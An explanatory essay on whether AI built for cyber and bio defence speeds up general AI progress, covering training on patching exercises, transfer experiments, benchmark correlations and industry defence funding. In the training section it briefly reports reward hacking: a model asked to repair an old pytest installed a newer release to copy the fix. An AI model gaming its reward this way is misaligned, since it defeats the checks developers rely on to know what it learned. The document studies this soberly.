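# Whether building AI for defence also speeds up general AI capabilities

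## What does it mean for defensive AI to speed up general capabilities?

Companies, governments and researchers use artificial intelligence defensively to look for flaws in software, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and search for vaccines. Some of this work goes best with the strongest general-purpose models, but progress in those models also makes new kinds of attack possible. Building and funding AI defences may therefore help bring about the threats they are meant to counter. People in AI safety and AI policy disagree about how strong this effect is and whether it should deter anyone from building or funding such defences.

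Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a general-purpose language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic describes its models' earlier skill at security tasks as a byproduct of building generally useful assistants. Rather than wait for further gains of this kind, the company assigned a small research team to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit), patching them and testing simulated systems for weak points. By Anthropic's own assessment, the new model matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a slower and more expensive model, in many aspects of cybersecurity.

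The team's work went into the general model, not a separate security product. A volunteer using Sonnet 4.5 to patch an open-source library relies on the same parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as an engineer using it to write code for an AI experiment. If practice at patching made the model a better programmer overall, the defensive project also gave AI researchers a better tool, and the next model may come a little sooner. The comparison with Opus 4.1 concerns security skills, so it doesn't show whether the practice improved the model's programming in general.

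### Terms

A *defensive application* is a use of AI whose purpose is to prevent, detect or limit harm. The definition is based on purpose because the same technology can often be used for both defence and attack. For example, a software maintainer and a thief can run the same program to find flaws. *General capabilities* are skills such as coding, reasoning and long autonomous work that carry over to many tasks, including AI research.

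A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models at a given date. An *older model* is a general model that newer ones have overtaken but that people can still use. Sonnet 4.5 was close to the frontier when it came out and is now an older model, though its capabilities haven't changed. A *narrow model* is trained for one domain, such as protein structure, and cannot do general work. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone, including attackers, can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

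Much of what a model achieves in practice depends on its *scaffold*, the software around it that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its results. A scaffold for security work might let the model run a program, watch it crash, propose a patch and run the program again, all without changing the model's parameters.

### Two kinds of spillover

*Capability spillover* is general AI progress that happens, or happens sooner, because of defensive work. *Offensive spillover* is the help that a defensive tool or finding gives attackers. A program that finds flaws in web servers causes offensive spillover when a criminal runs it on a server before the owner does. The same program causes capability spillover when the techniques behind it improve the next general model, even if no criminal uses it.

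Capability spillover and help to attackers can each occur without the other. A researcher who publishes an unpatched flaw helps attackers but does not improve any AI model. When a hospital pays for a frontier model to monitor its network, the fees help fund the developer's next training run without helping attackers. The two problems also need different remedies. Restricting a tool to vetted defenders limits how much it helps attackers, but it does little about capability spillover, because the developer already has access to the tool.

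Anthropic's choices for Sonnet 4.5 show how easily a precaution can address only one kind of spillover. CyberScoop reported that the company said it had focused on vulnerability discovery, patching and basic penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), which it thought would benefit defenders, "as opposed to dominantly offensive capabilities". That focus addresses offensive spillover but offers no obvious protection against capability spillover, since patching is, if anything, closer to everyday programming than breaking into systems is.

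Official discussion of AI for defence mostly concerns the risk that it will also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a useful example because more than 100 experts guided it and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its chapter on societal resilience describes how AI can help defenders sort malware, find unknown software flaws and speed up work on medical countermeasures, but warns that developing such capabilities "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities". Its examples of this all involve misuse or attack. Tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help criminals exploit them, and systems that help a government analyse large streams of data could be used for surveillance. In biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have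 the advantage and that AI may widen it.

Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers, investors and researchers have to weigh whether a defensive development brings a net security benefit or tilts the balance towards attackers. They do not include faster general progress in that assessment. Elsewhere they recognise that progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, but they do not connect that prospect with defensive work when discussing the balance between offence and defence.

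The resilience chapter focuses more on the risk that society will spend too little on defence. The benefits are diffuse, so each company or agency has reason to let others pay. One measure Bengio and colleagues list is for governments to encourage frontier companies to give defenders early and discounted access to their models. That may well be good policy, but it also makes defenders customers of frontier companies, and an assessment that counts only help to attackers will miss any effects of that.

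### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a strategy he called *differential technological development*. He argued that bans are a weak safeguard, because a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, and a single breach of a ban on a weapon such as a self-replicating nanobot could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore wanted to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered advances that help offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible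 country made them.

Bostrom at that time also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other risks. For instance, it could give advice on policy and shorten the period in which dangerous nanotechnology existed without a defence. The difficulty was therefore already present in the first statement of the strategy, which recommended a general technology, dangerous in itself, for its protective uses. The argument assumes that the danger would be about the same whenever superintelligence arrived. If extra years would leave people better prepared, then getting it early has a drawback, even if it was always going to come.

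Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the strategy into advice for research funders and regulators. They drew on climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm done by other technologies. They proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and favouring those that reduce it, whether by defending against a dangerous technology, making it safer or substituting for it. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to have some power over when it arrives, and they found that both are sometimes possible. In the original abstract, they added that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. General AI models are hard to fit into this approach because it first requires separating technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it. A funder can tell a vaccine from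 a pathogen, but a model that writes patches, exploits and AI research code belongs in both groups.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider public in November 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin called his programme *d/acc*, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restated its core aim of building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. Capability spillover is mainly a concern for the part of d/acc that runs on strong general AI, since much of what he has in mind, such as cleaner indoor air and open-source vaccines, needs no frontier model.

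The criticism of his essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They said the world could concentrate on building good defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if it is three years away, the world must also slow down dangerous technologies. Capability spillover strengthens this objection to d/acc, because it means that some ways of speeding up defences also speed up the dangerous technologies.

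In March 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied the strategy to AI itself. Its paper *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues for speeding up selected applications, such as forecasting tools, automated negotiation, automated safety research and screening for dangerous pathogens, through means such as better data and scaffolds. Forethought thinks applications with obvious commercial value might arrive a few weeks or months sooner, and neglected ones many months or even years sooner. It argues that small gains could still matter a great deal when AI is advancing quickly, because a few months might determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses.

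Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) separates applications that are peripheral to AI progress from those that might feed back into it. Its example of a peripheral application is automated negotiation, which could shorten the time to advanced AI by adding to hype and investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought judges the net effect very likely to be small. Automating research in one field, by contrast, may help to automate research in another. Forethought offers no measurements for either judgement. Software security seems closer to research automation than to negotiation, because much of AI research consists of writing and repairing code.

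### Protection gained against time lost

For applications that do speed up AI progress, Forethought proposes comparing the expected benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if it had the extra time instead. Someone who thinks early AI is very dangerous will give more weight to the extra time, but Forethought expects that on almost any view some applications will be worth building despite the lost time.

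Suppose a defence arrives at date *D* and the threat it answers arrives at date *T*, so that defenders have a head start of *T* − *D*. A defensive project brings the defence forward by *d* months, but its capability spillover also brings the threat forward by *s* months, so the head start changes by *d* − *s*. With invented figures of six months for *d* and half a month for *s*, the head start grows by five and a half months. For the same *d*, any spillover of less than six months would still leave defenders better off against that particular threat.

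However, *s* also applies to other threats, because general capabilities bring many dangers forward together, including ones the project offers no defence against. In the invented example, a project on software flaws takes half a month from people preparing for engineered pathogens and from people working on how to keep advanced AI under human control. A defensive project can therefore do several times more good than harm in its own field and still do harm on balance, if the other dangers are grave enough and the lost time would have been useful.

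Both *d* and *s* have to be *counterfactual effects*, differences from what would have happened without the project. Bengio and colleagues apply the same standard when they define a model's marginal risk as the risk that its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a rival company would have trained the same coding skills a month later, the project brought them forward by a month at most. People who discount a project's contribution to general progress because that progress would have come anyway should apply the same test to the protection it provides, particularly where customers were ready to pay for it. The two discounts can differ. A tool for securing software that unpaid volunteers maintain might otherwise have waited years for a sponsor, while adding almost nothing to the coding skill of models that large companies already train for profit.

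### Using, adapting and training

The amount of spillover to expect depends first on what the defender does with the model. The lightest option is to use an existing one. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reports that before Claude Opus 4.6 launched in February 2026, Anthropic's testers gave it Python, debuggers and fuzzers (programs that feed software odd input until something breaks), but no specific instructions or specialised knowledge. It found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. Anthropic then began reporting flaws to the software's maintainers and contributing patches that humans had reviewed. None of this changed the model's parameters. But Axios' term "out-of-the-box" describes how the skill was tested and doesn't show whether earlier training had targeted it. Anthropic had already assigned a team to work on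 these skills for Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 may have benefited from that work.

A defender can also adapt an existing model, either by building a scaffold for the job or by fine-tuning, which is further training on data from the task. The gain may be limited to the defender's own system. For example, if a bank fine-tunes its own copy of a model to recognise fraud, no one else's model improves. The gain spreads if a developer uses the data or the method in its next general-purpose model.

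Defensive work has the most scope to speed up general capabilities when it involves training a stronger general model, because every user gets the new skills, including the developer's own researchers. Sonnet 4.5 is a mixed case because security was one of several aims. Anthropic would presumably have built the model without that aim, so the counterfactual effect is whatever the small security team added to the model's general skill.

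Defensive work could advance general AI in three ways. Training a model with a *verifiable reward* (a signal that a program can check automatically, such as whether a patch stops a crash) could give it skills that carry over to other work. The fees that defenders pay for frontier models could help finance the next generation. A company or a government could also be persuaded by the need for defence to build a stronger model than it would otherwise have risked building. A defender who only uses an existing model adds nothing to its training but still pays the developer, and a striking result, such as the discovery of 500 unknown flaws, can become an argument for building the next model.

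## Does training a model for defensive tasks make it better at other things?

Training is the most direct way for defensive work to add to general progress, because it changes the model itself. Software security is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check whether a patch stops an attack, so a developer can grade huge numbers of attempts without paying an expert to read them. Capability spillover occurs if the training also makes the model better at tasks unrelated to security.

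### From a known flaw to a reward

Each practice exercise starts with a flaw that people have already found and fixed. The public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025 alone, but an entry often contains little more than a description, a classification and some links. To practise, a model also needs a working copy of the vulnerable program and a way to tell whether a fix succeeded. Experts report spending 5 to 24 hours building one such exercise by hand. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a group of AI agents that builds one in 48 minutes on average.

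One agent gathers technical details from the web, and another writes the tests and a reference fix. A separate agent installs the vulnerable program in a container (an isolated software environment) without seeing the tests or the fix, so it can't rig the installation to produce the expected result. Other agents then run all the parts together and repair any mismatches.

Each exercise has one set of tests that attacks the program and another that checks its ordinary functions. The attack must succeed before the reference fix and fail after it, and the ordinary functions must work both times. Without the second set of tests, a model could pass by deleting the feature that the attacker exploits.

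The model in training receives the vulnerable program and a description of the problem, written like a user's bug report. It reads the code, runs commands, edits files and submits a fix. The verifiable reward is 1 if the fix passes both sets of tests and 0 otherwise.

In reinforcement learning, training uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters. One common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The Chinese company Xiaomi used groups of sixteen for its MiMo-V2.6 models, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Suppose four of the sixteen attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failures less likely. The model learns nothing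 from a task it always solves or never solves, because every attempt scores zero.

Xiaomi's own security exercises cover only the first half of a repair, reproducing the bug. The model gets a program and a description of a bug and must construct an input that triggers it. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source software and has produced tens of thousands of confirmed cases. A complex program can crash in dozens of places, so the grader accepts a crash only if the type of error and the function where it occurs match the original report. Xiaomi calls reproducing bugs a foundational offensive skill. Defenders need it too, since a team that can't reproduce a flaw will struggle to show that its patch works.

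*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, finds that running a program often gives only a weak signal, or none, of whether a vulnerability has been repaired. Some systems instead reward a patch for resembling the one a human wrote. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) proposes rewarding patches that have the same meaning as the human one even if the wording differs, again without running them. A model trained this way practises writing patches, but probably learns less about running a program and responding to the results.

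Automatic construction also produces faulty exercises. When Luo and colleagues tried their system on recent flaws, it reported 499 successes, and human checkers rejected 187 of them. The most common fault was that agents had built a mock-up instead of the real software.

Even a sound defensive exercise can reward cheating, so how much general skill it teaches depends partly on how hard it is to cheat. During Xiaomi's work on general bug-fixing tasks, a model was asked to repair an old version of the testing tool pytest. It installed a newer release and read the fix there. Finding the fix this way earns the reward but teaches the model little about repair. Xiaomi responded by cutting network access, clearing out leftover solutions and setting the reward to zero for confirmed cheating. Such cheating stayed below 2% of attempts in the final run.

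### Why the practice might carry over

Apart from the attack, a patching exercise is ordinary bug-fixing. Xiaomi's general coding tasks use the same two checks. Some tests must fail before the reference patch and pass after it, and others must pass both times. In both kinds of task, the model has to navigate unfamiliar code, trace a fault across several files and fix it without breaking anything else. Engineers do much the same when they fix the code for an AI experiment.

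The tasks are also long. The average attempt in Xiaomi's training, across all subjects, used between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Practice at carrying a plan through dozens of commands and failed tests could help a model with any task it has to complete unsupervised.

Transfer can happen between subjects that have less in common. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 logic puzzles, with a program checking the answers. The model then did better on problems from mathematics competitions, although its training included none. It also began to reflect on its reasoning and verify its steps. This is encouraging evidence for transfer in general, but we can't infer from it how much a frontier model would gain from patching software, because the model was small and logic puzzles and competition problems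 both reward careful deduction.

### An experiment with patching tasks

Luo and colleagues tested how training a model on security exercises affects its other skills. They had Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, work through more than 1,000 of their exercises, and recorded its actions. They then trained Qwen3-32B, a much weaker open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate about 4,000 of these records.

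On LiveCVEBench, the paper's own benchmark of recent security flaws, the model's success rate rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. On PatchEval, an existing set of flaws reproduced by experts, it rose from 5.7% to 23.6%. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench, a test of wider skill with 80 varied tasks performed by typing commands, from 12.5% (10 tasks) to 28.8% (23 tasks). Four of the additional successes were in security, but three were in debugging and two were in training machine-learning models, a skill directly relevant to AI research.

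Training also changed how the model worked. Before training, it took about 16 steps per task and submitted fixes without checking them. Afterwards, it took about 58 steps, exploring the code and testing its changes. This supports the idea that the exercises taught a way of working as well as facts about security.

Luo and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on 4,000 records of general terminal work from SETA, a collection of 400 tasks. That copy scored 27.5% on Terminal-Bench, one task fewer than the copy trained on security. Another copy, trained on only 3,000 security records, scored 31.3%, two tasks more than the copy trained on the larger security set. On an 80-task test, differences this small could easily be chance. Security exercises seem to have been about as useful as general ones for teaching general terminal work, so a developer who wanted only the general skill would not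 have needed them.

The experiment provides less evidence about frontier models. Qwen3-32B learned by copying a stronger model, Opus 4.5, so it may have picked up general habits that it could also have learned from records of many other tasks. Even after this training, it scored well below Opus 4.5, which got 48.8% on Terminal-Bench. A company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to copy, so it must rely more on learning from rewards.

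Xiaomi did use rewards, and on a far larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. But only 4% of the training tasks were security tasks, compared with 68% for coding, so nobody can tell from this run what the security tasks contributed.

A smaller Xiaomi experiment came close to answering this question. The company trained separate copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on coding, security, office work and visual design. The security copy practised on about 1,000 tasks, and its score on a test of reproducing vulnerabilities rose from 31.3 to 47.0. But *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report a coding score for that copy or a security score for the coding copy. Xiaomi has released the starting model, the tasks and the training software, so other researchers could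 measure both.

### Models that specialise in security

Training a model on text about security has had a different effect from training it on security tasks. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and continued its pre-training (the stage in which a model learns by predicting text) on roughly 12 billion tokens. The text was mostly about security, with some general educational material mixed in to limit forgetting. The model's average score rose by almost four points on nine security tests but fell by more than one and a half points on six general tests. Among the general tests, common-sense reasoning dropped from 73.2 to 69.9, while school mathematics rose slightly, from 81.7 to 82.0.

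Suryanto and colleagues ran the same tests on security models from other teams. Foundation-Sec-8B, from the networking company Cisco, and Llama-Primus-Merged, from the security company Trend Micro, are both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and show a similar trade-off.

| Starting model | Security version | Main training material | Security score | General score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
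| Qwen3-32B | CVE-Factory model | Records of patching work | 5.3 → 35.8 | 12.5 → 28.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RedSage-8B-Base | Security text | 80.8 → 84.6 | 70.9 → 69.2 | Suryanto and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Security text | 75.4 → 76.9 | 61.2 → 60.2 | Suryanto and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-Primus-Merged | Security text and some worked answers | 68.5 → 71.2 | 68.2 → 66.7 | Suryanto and colleagues |

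The first row uses LiveCVEBench and Terminal-Bench, where the model has to carry out a task. The other rows average tests that consist largely of short-answer questions, so the sizes of their changes aren't comparable with those in the first row. A model like RedSage could also keep its score on Terminal-Bench while losing points on short-answer tests.

Some security models score higher than general ones on general tests. The finished version of RedSage averaged 74.3, against 65.9 for Qwen3-8B, the general assistant built on the same base. Suryanto and colleagues present this as evidence that their security training can help general reasoning. But the gain may have come from the general material they also used, because general performance fell after training on security text and recovered only once they added general instructions and examples of preferred answers. A version trained on the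 general material without the security data would have shown which explanation was right.

Cisco's later reasoning model poses the same difficulty. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on about two million examples, just over a quarter of them in security and about a third in mathematics and code. Cisco then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in security, mathematics and following instructions. Compared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant from the same family, the Cisco model did far better at matching a flaw to the underlying type of weakness (75.3% against 53.1%). It did worse on competition mathematics (43.3% against 47.9%) and slightly worse on a short programming test (79.9% against 82.3%, a gap within the margin of error). The two models scored level on school mathematics.

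On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, the Cisco model scored 62.6% and Meta's scored 25.4%. Much of the difference may come from the chat and instruction data. Cisco and Meta trained their models by different recipes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the security training helped or hurt.

A team building a security tool has little reason to test it on unrelated tasks such as competition mathematics. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) highlights only security results for CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest outperformed OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, two general reasoning models, at linking vulnerabilities and bug reports to known weaknesses. Such a model can be valuable to defenders without advancing general AI, but security scores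 alone can't confirm that CyberPal 2.0 has no wider effect.

The patching experiment and the specialised models probably had different results more because of the form of the training than because of its subject. Training on more text gives a small model new facts but may crowd out others. Training on tasks in a working environment gives a model practice in investigation and repair, which other work also requires. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the patching experiment also differed in model size, in the tests used and in having a stronger model to imitate. If the explanation is right, a bank that trains a small model on security manuals has little reason to worry about capability spillover, while a frontier company has more reason to worry if it adds thousands of executable patching tasks to the training of its next general model.

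### When security skill comes from general training

General training can also make a model better at defensive tasks. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the copy of Qwen3-32B that trained on general terminal tasks got better at patching. Its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, a little over half the gain that the security exercises produced. On PatchEval, its gain was exactly half of theirs.

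A strong general model can beat a specialist built on a weaker one. In tests by Suryanto and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 80.8 on security before they gave it any security training, while Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a specialist of about the same size, averaged 76.9. They concluded that the choice of starting model matters a great deal.

Claude Mythos Preview is the most striking case. After the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave selected companies access so that they could secure their software. Security Management's *Project Glasswing* quotes a CyberScoop report that the model "was not trained specifically for cybersecurity purposes" and that its coding and reasoning abilities had proved effective at finding flaws. This information presumably comes from Anthropic, since outsiders can't inspect the training data.

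The word "specifically" still allows for some security training. A general model can have security exercises in its training, as MiMo-V2.6 does, without being a security model. Data or methods from Anthropic's earlier security work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have gone into later models.

If the account is broadly right, it weakens the claim that defensive work speeds up general AI progress. Anthropic would have brought the model to a new level of security skill by improving its programming and reasoning, which it already had ample commercial reasons to do. Removing every security exercise from the training might have delayed the model's general abilities very little.

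The same account strengthens the claim that strong defence depends on frontier models. If the best flaw-finder is the best general model, defenders can't get a better one by training a specialist model, and have to wait for a company to improve general capabilities. Defenders could still speed up AI progress by paying for these models and giving companies a justification for building stronger ones, even if training on defensive tasks added nothing to the models' abilities.

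Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, had already treated advances in general AI capabilities as advances in security capabilities. They cited OpenAI's o3, which came two months after o1 and scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, up from o1's 48.9%. They took the trend to mean that AI could become more useful to attackers than people had expected. The trend also applies to defenders, who use the same programming skill.

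A model that is stronger overall isn't always better at a specific task. Yang and colleagues report that Cisco's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 75.3% at matching flaws to types of weakness, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model overall, scored 72.8%. Targeted training can evidently improve a small model a lot on a narrow, well-defined task.

### Correlating defence with general capability

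Ren and colleagues took a statistical approach to this question in *Safetywashing* (2024), before most of these models existed. They asked whether common AI safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general capability. The title refers to the danger that companies will present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

The method starts with a group of models and their scores on many general benchmarks. To put the benchmarks on one scale, it subtracts each benchmark's average from the scores and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. This combination is the general capability score. For instance, a model that is 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9 standard deviations above average on three equally weighted benchmarks is about 1.0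 above average overall. Finally, the method correlates this score with the models' scores on the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many safety benchmarks.

The results from Luo and colleagues are enough for a small worked example for a defensive benchmark. The example uses the Terminal-Bench score in place of a general score, which a full analysis would derive from many tests.

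| Model | Terminal-Bench | Rank | LiveCVEBench | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.75 | 1 | 41.27 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.00 | 2 | 34.39 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 37.50 | 3 | 24.87 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.25 | 4 | 19.58 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.75 | 5 | 20.11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 13.75 | 6 | 10.58 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.50 | 7 | 5.29 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For *n* models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Only Qwen3-Coder-480B and Claude Sonnet 4 change places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/336, or about 0.96. Based on these seven models, a patching benchmark is close to being another test of general terminal skill.

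When the copy of Qwen3-32B trained on 4,000 security records is added, it ranks sixth of the eight models on Terminal-Bench but second on LiveCVEBench, ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Σ*d*² rises to 22 and the correlation falls to about 0.74. One deliberately specialised model can weaken a relationship that looked almost fixed because the original seven reflect how developers usually train models and don't show what happens when someone trains specifically for defence.

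The correlation of 0.96 doesn't show whether defensive work causes general progress. Practice at patching might improve general skill, or general skill might improve patching. A larger budget for data and computing could also raise both scores without either skill contributing to the other. Even if the correlation were low, a defensive project could still speed up general progress, because its fees could pay for the next general model.

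To find the cause, a developer would have to train two copies of the same strong model with equal computing power, one on security exercises and the other on ordinary coding tasks, and then compare them on unrelated work. A third copy given neither would show how much the extra training helped. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with a small model and found almost no difference between security and general tasks. If the same were true of frontier models, security exercises would still improve a general model, but only by about as much as the ordinary coding tasks they replaced.

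## How much does defensive work add to progress that would happen anyway?

Even if security exercises teach a model no more than ordinary coding tasks would, the people who use it for defence still pay for it, and the developer can spend that money on its next general model. How much this speeds up progress depends on how much of the money the developer would have earned anyway and how much computing power the defensive work uses.

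### From a security sale to a training run

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a bank pays an AI developer $100 to search its code for vulnerabilities. If the computing power for the search costs $50, and the developer splits the rest evenly between research and other expenses, that leaves $25 for improving its models.

Investors can add to this sum, because a company with growing sales can raise money based on the sales it expects later. A dollar of new revenue may therefore bring in more than a dollar of funding. Much of the money buys computing power, which makes larger training runs possible. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the general model it launched in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far. The run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation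 in AI training. The first organisations to get Astra were members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders.

It is hard to say how much of a developer's revenue comes from defence, because a company that pays for a general model to scan old code can also use it to write new code. If the company would have bought the model for programming anyway, defence adds only the revenue from the scans. But worry about attacks may persuade a cautious bank to sign its first contract with an AI company, and defence would then account for some of the bank's later spending on unrelated work.

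### What the companies have pledged

The largest published sums for AI defence are mostly free or cheaper use of the funding companies' own models. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it pledged up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million was for the open-source security organisations Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million for open-source software. This is also in usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

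OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion for defenders, which the company wants them to use within six months. Priority goes to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the billion as credit toward OpenAI's own products. An earlier OpenAI offer to water utilities and states hit by attacks was worth up to $1 million.

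| Date (2026) | Company | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Usage credits |
| April | Anthropic | $4 million | Donations to open-source organisations |
| August | Anthropic | $35 million | Usage credits for open-source developers |
| September | OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships |

A credit brings in no revenue when a defender uses it. It costs the developer less than its face value, because the developer pays only for computing power and staff time. If serving a customer costs half the list price, as in the bank example, $100 million in credits costs Anthropic $50 million. Recipients of the $4 million in donations can spend it on human programmers instead of AI.

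Free credits can still lead to capability spillover if recipients become paying customers. Once the Glasswing credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. If a scan uses nine input tokens for each output token, the average price is (9 × $25 + $125) / 10 = $35 per million tokens, and $100 million in credits covers about 2.9 trillion tokens. If participants then paid for the same amount of scanning, Anthropic would receive $100 million.

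Many of the organisations in Project Glasswing could afford to pay for AI security tools. The launch partners include Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Anthropic has since added about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Some have already seen results worth paying for. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. An opinion piece in Mint suggests that AI companies may be selling protection from threats they create, and warns that a security package could lock customers in by making it costly to switch suppliers.

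OpenAI's billion is less likely to lead to sales on the same scale, because it goes to organisations with little money for security. A small water utility that gets help with its old code may never become a large customer. It probably wouldn't have bought a frontier model without the subsidy, so the subsidy could improve its security a lot while adding little to OpenAI's revenue. More of the sales probably come from the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had already approved for Daybreak, which include cybersecurity companies and defence organisations. Other companies have also built more than 35 products and services on Daybreak models, so OpenAI can reach large businesses through tools they already use.

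Some offers are partly a gift and partly a sale. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement that gives American governments a 50% discount on usage and free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month. An agency with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licences but still pay half price for usage. OpenAI gains revenue if the agency would otherwise have bought nothing, and loses some if the agency would have paid full price.

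### Computing power spent on defence

Defensive work also takes computing power away from other uses. Over several months, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. A company can't add chips quickly, so while some are scanning code, it has fewer for training models. If a company with 100,000 chips used 2,000 to scan code for free for six months, it would have 2% less capacity for everything else during that period. Reserving a fixed share of chips for defence would make the loss permanent.

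Free scanning doesn't necessarily take computing power from training. The company might serve its paying customers more slowly, or scan at night when demand is low. But if the computing power does come out of research, free scanning slows the developer down, and can offset the gains from a good deal of paid work. In the bank example, each dollar of credit costs the developer 50 cents in computing power, while each dollar of sales provides 25 cents for research, so the developer would need two dollars of new sales to make up for each dollar of credit. With these invented proportions, Anthropic would need $200 million in additional sales to offset the effect on research of its $100 million in credits, and OpenAI would need $2 billion to offset a billion in credits.

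Free scanning uses chips a developer has now, while revenue pays for chips it will install later. A large defensive programme could therefore delay the developer's next model slightly and speed up the one after it.

### A worked estimate

The inputs to this hypothetical calculation aren't estimates for any real company. Suppose defence work makes a developer's research budget 2% larger, after subtracting the cost of free work and any sales the developer would have made anyway. Suppose also that the speed of progress grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the budget makes progress about 41% faster. This assumption reflects diminishing returns, since the best ideas usually get funded first and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

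If defence makes the budget 2% larger, progress is about 1% faster (√1.02 ≈ 1.01). In a year, the developer makes progress that would otherwise have taken a year and about four days (365 × 0.00995 ≈ 3.6). If defence makes the budget 10% larger, progress is about 4.9% faster (√1.10 ≈ 1.049), and the gain is about 18 days a year.

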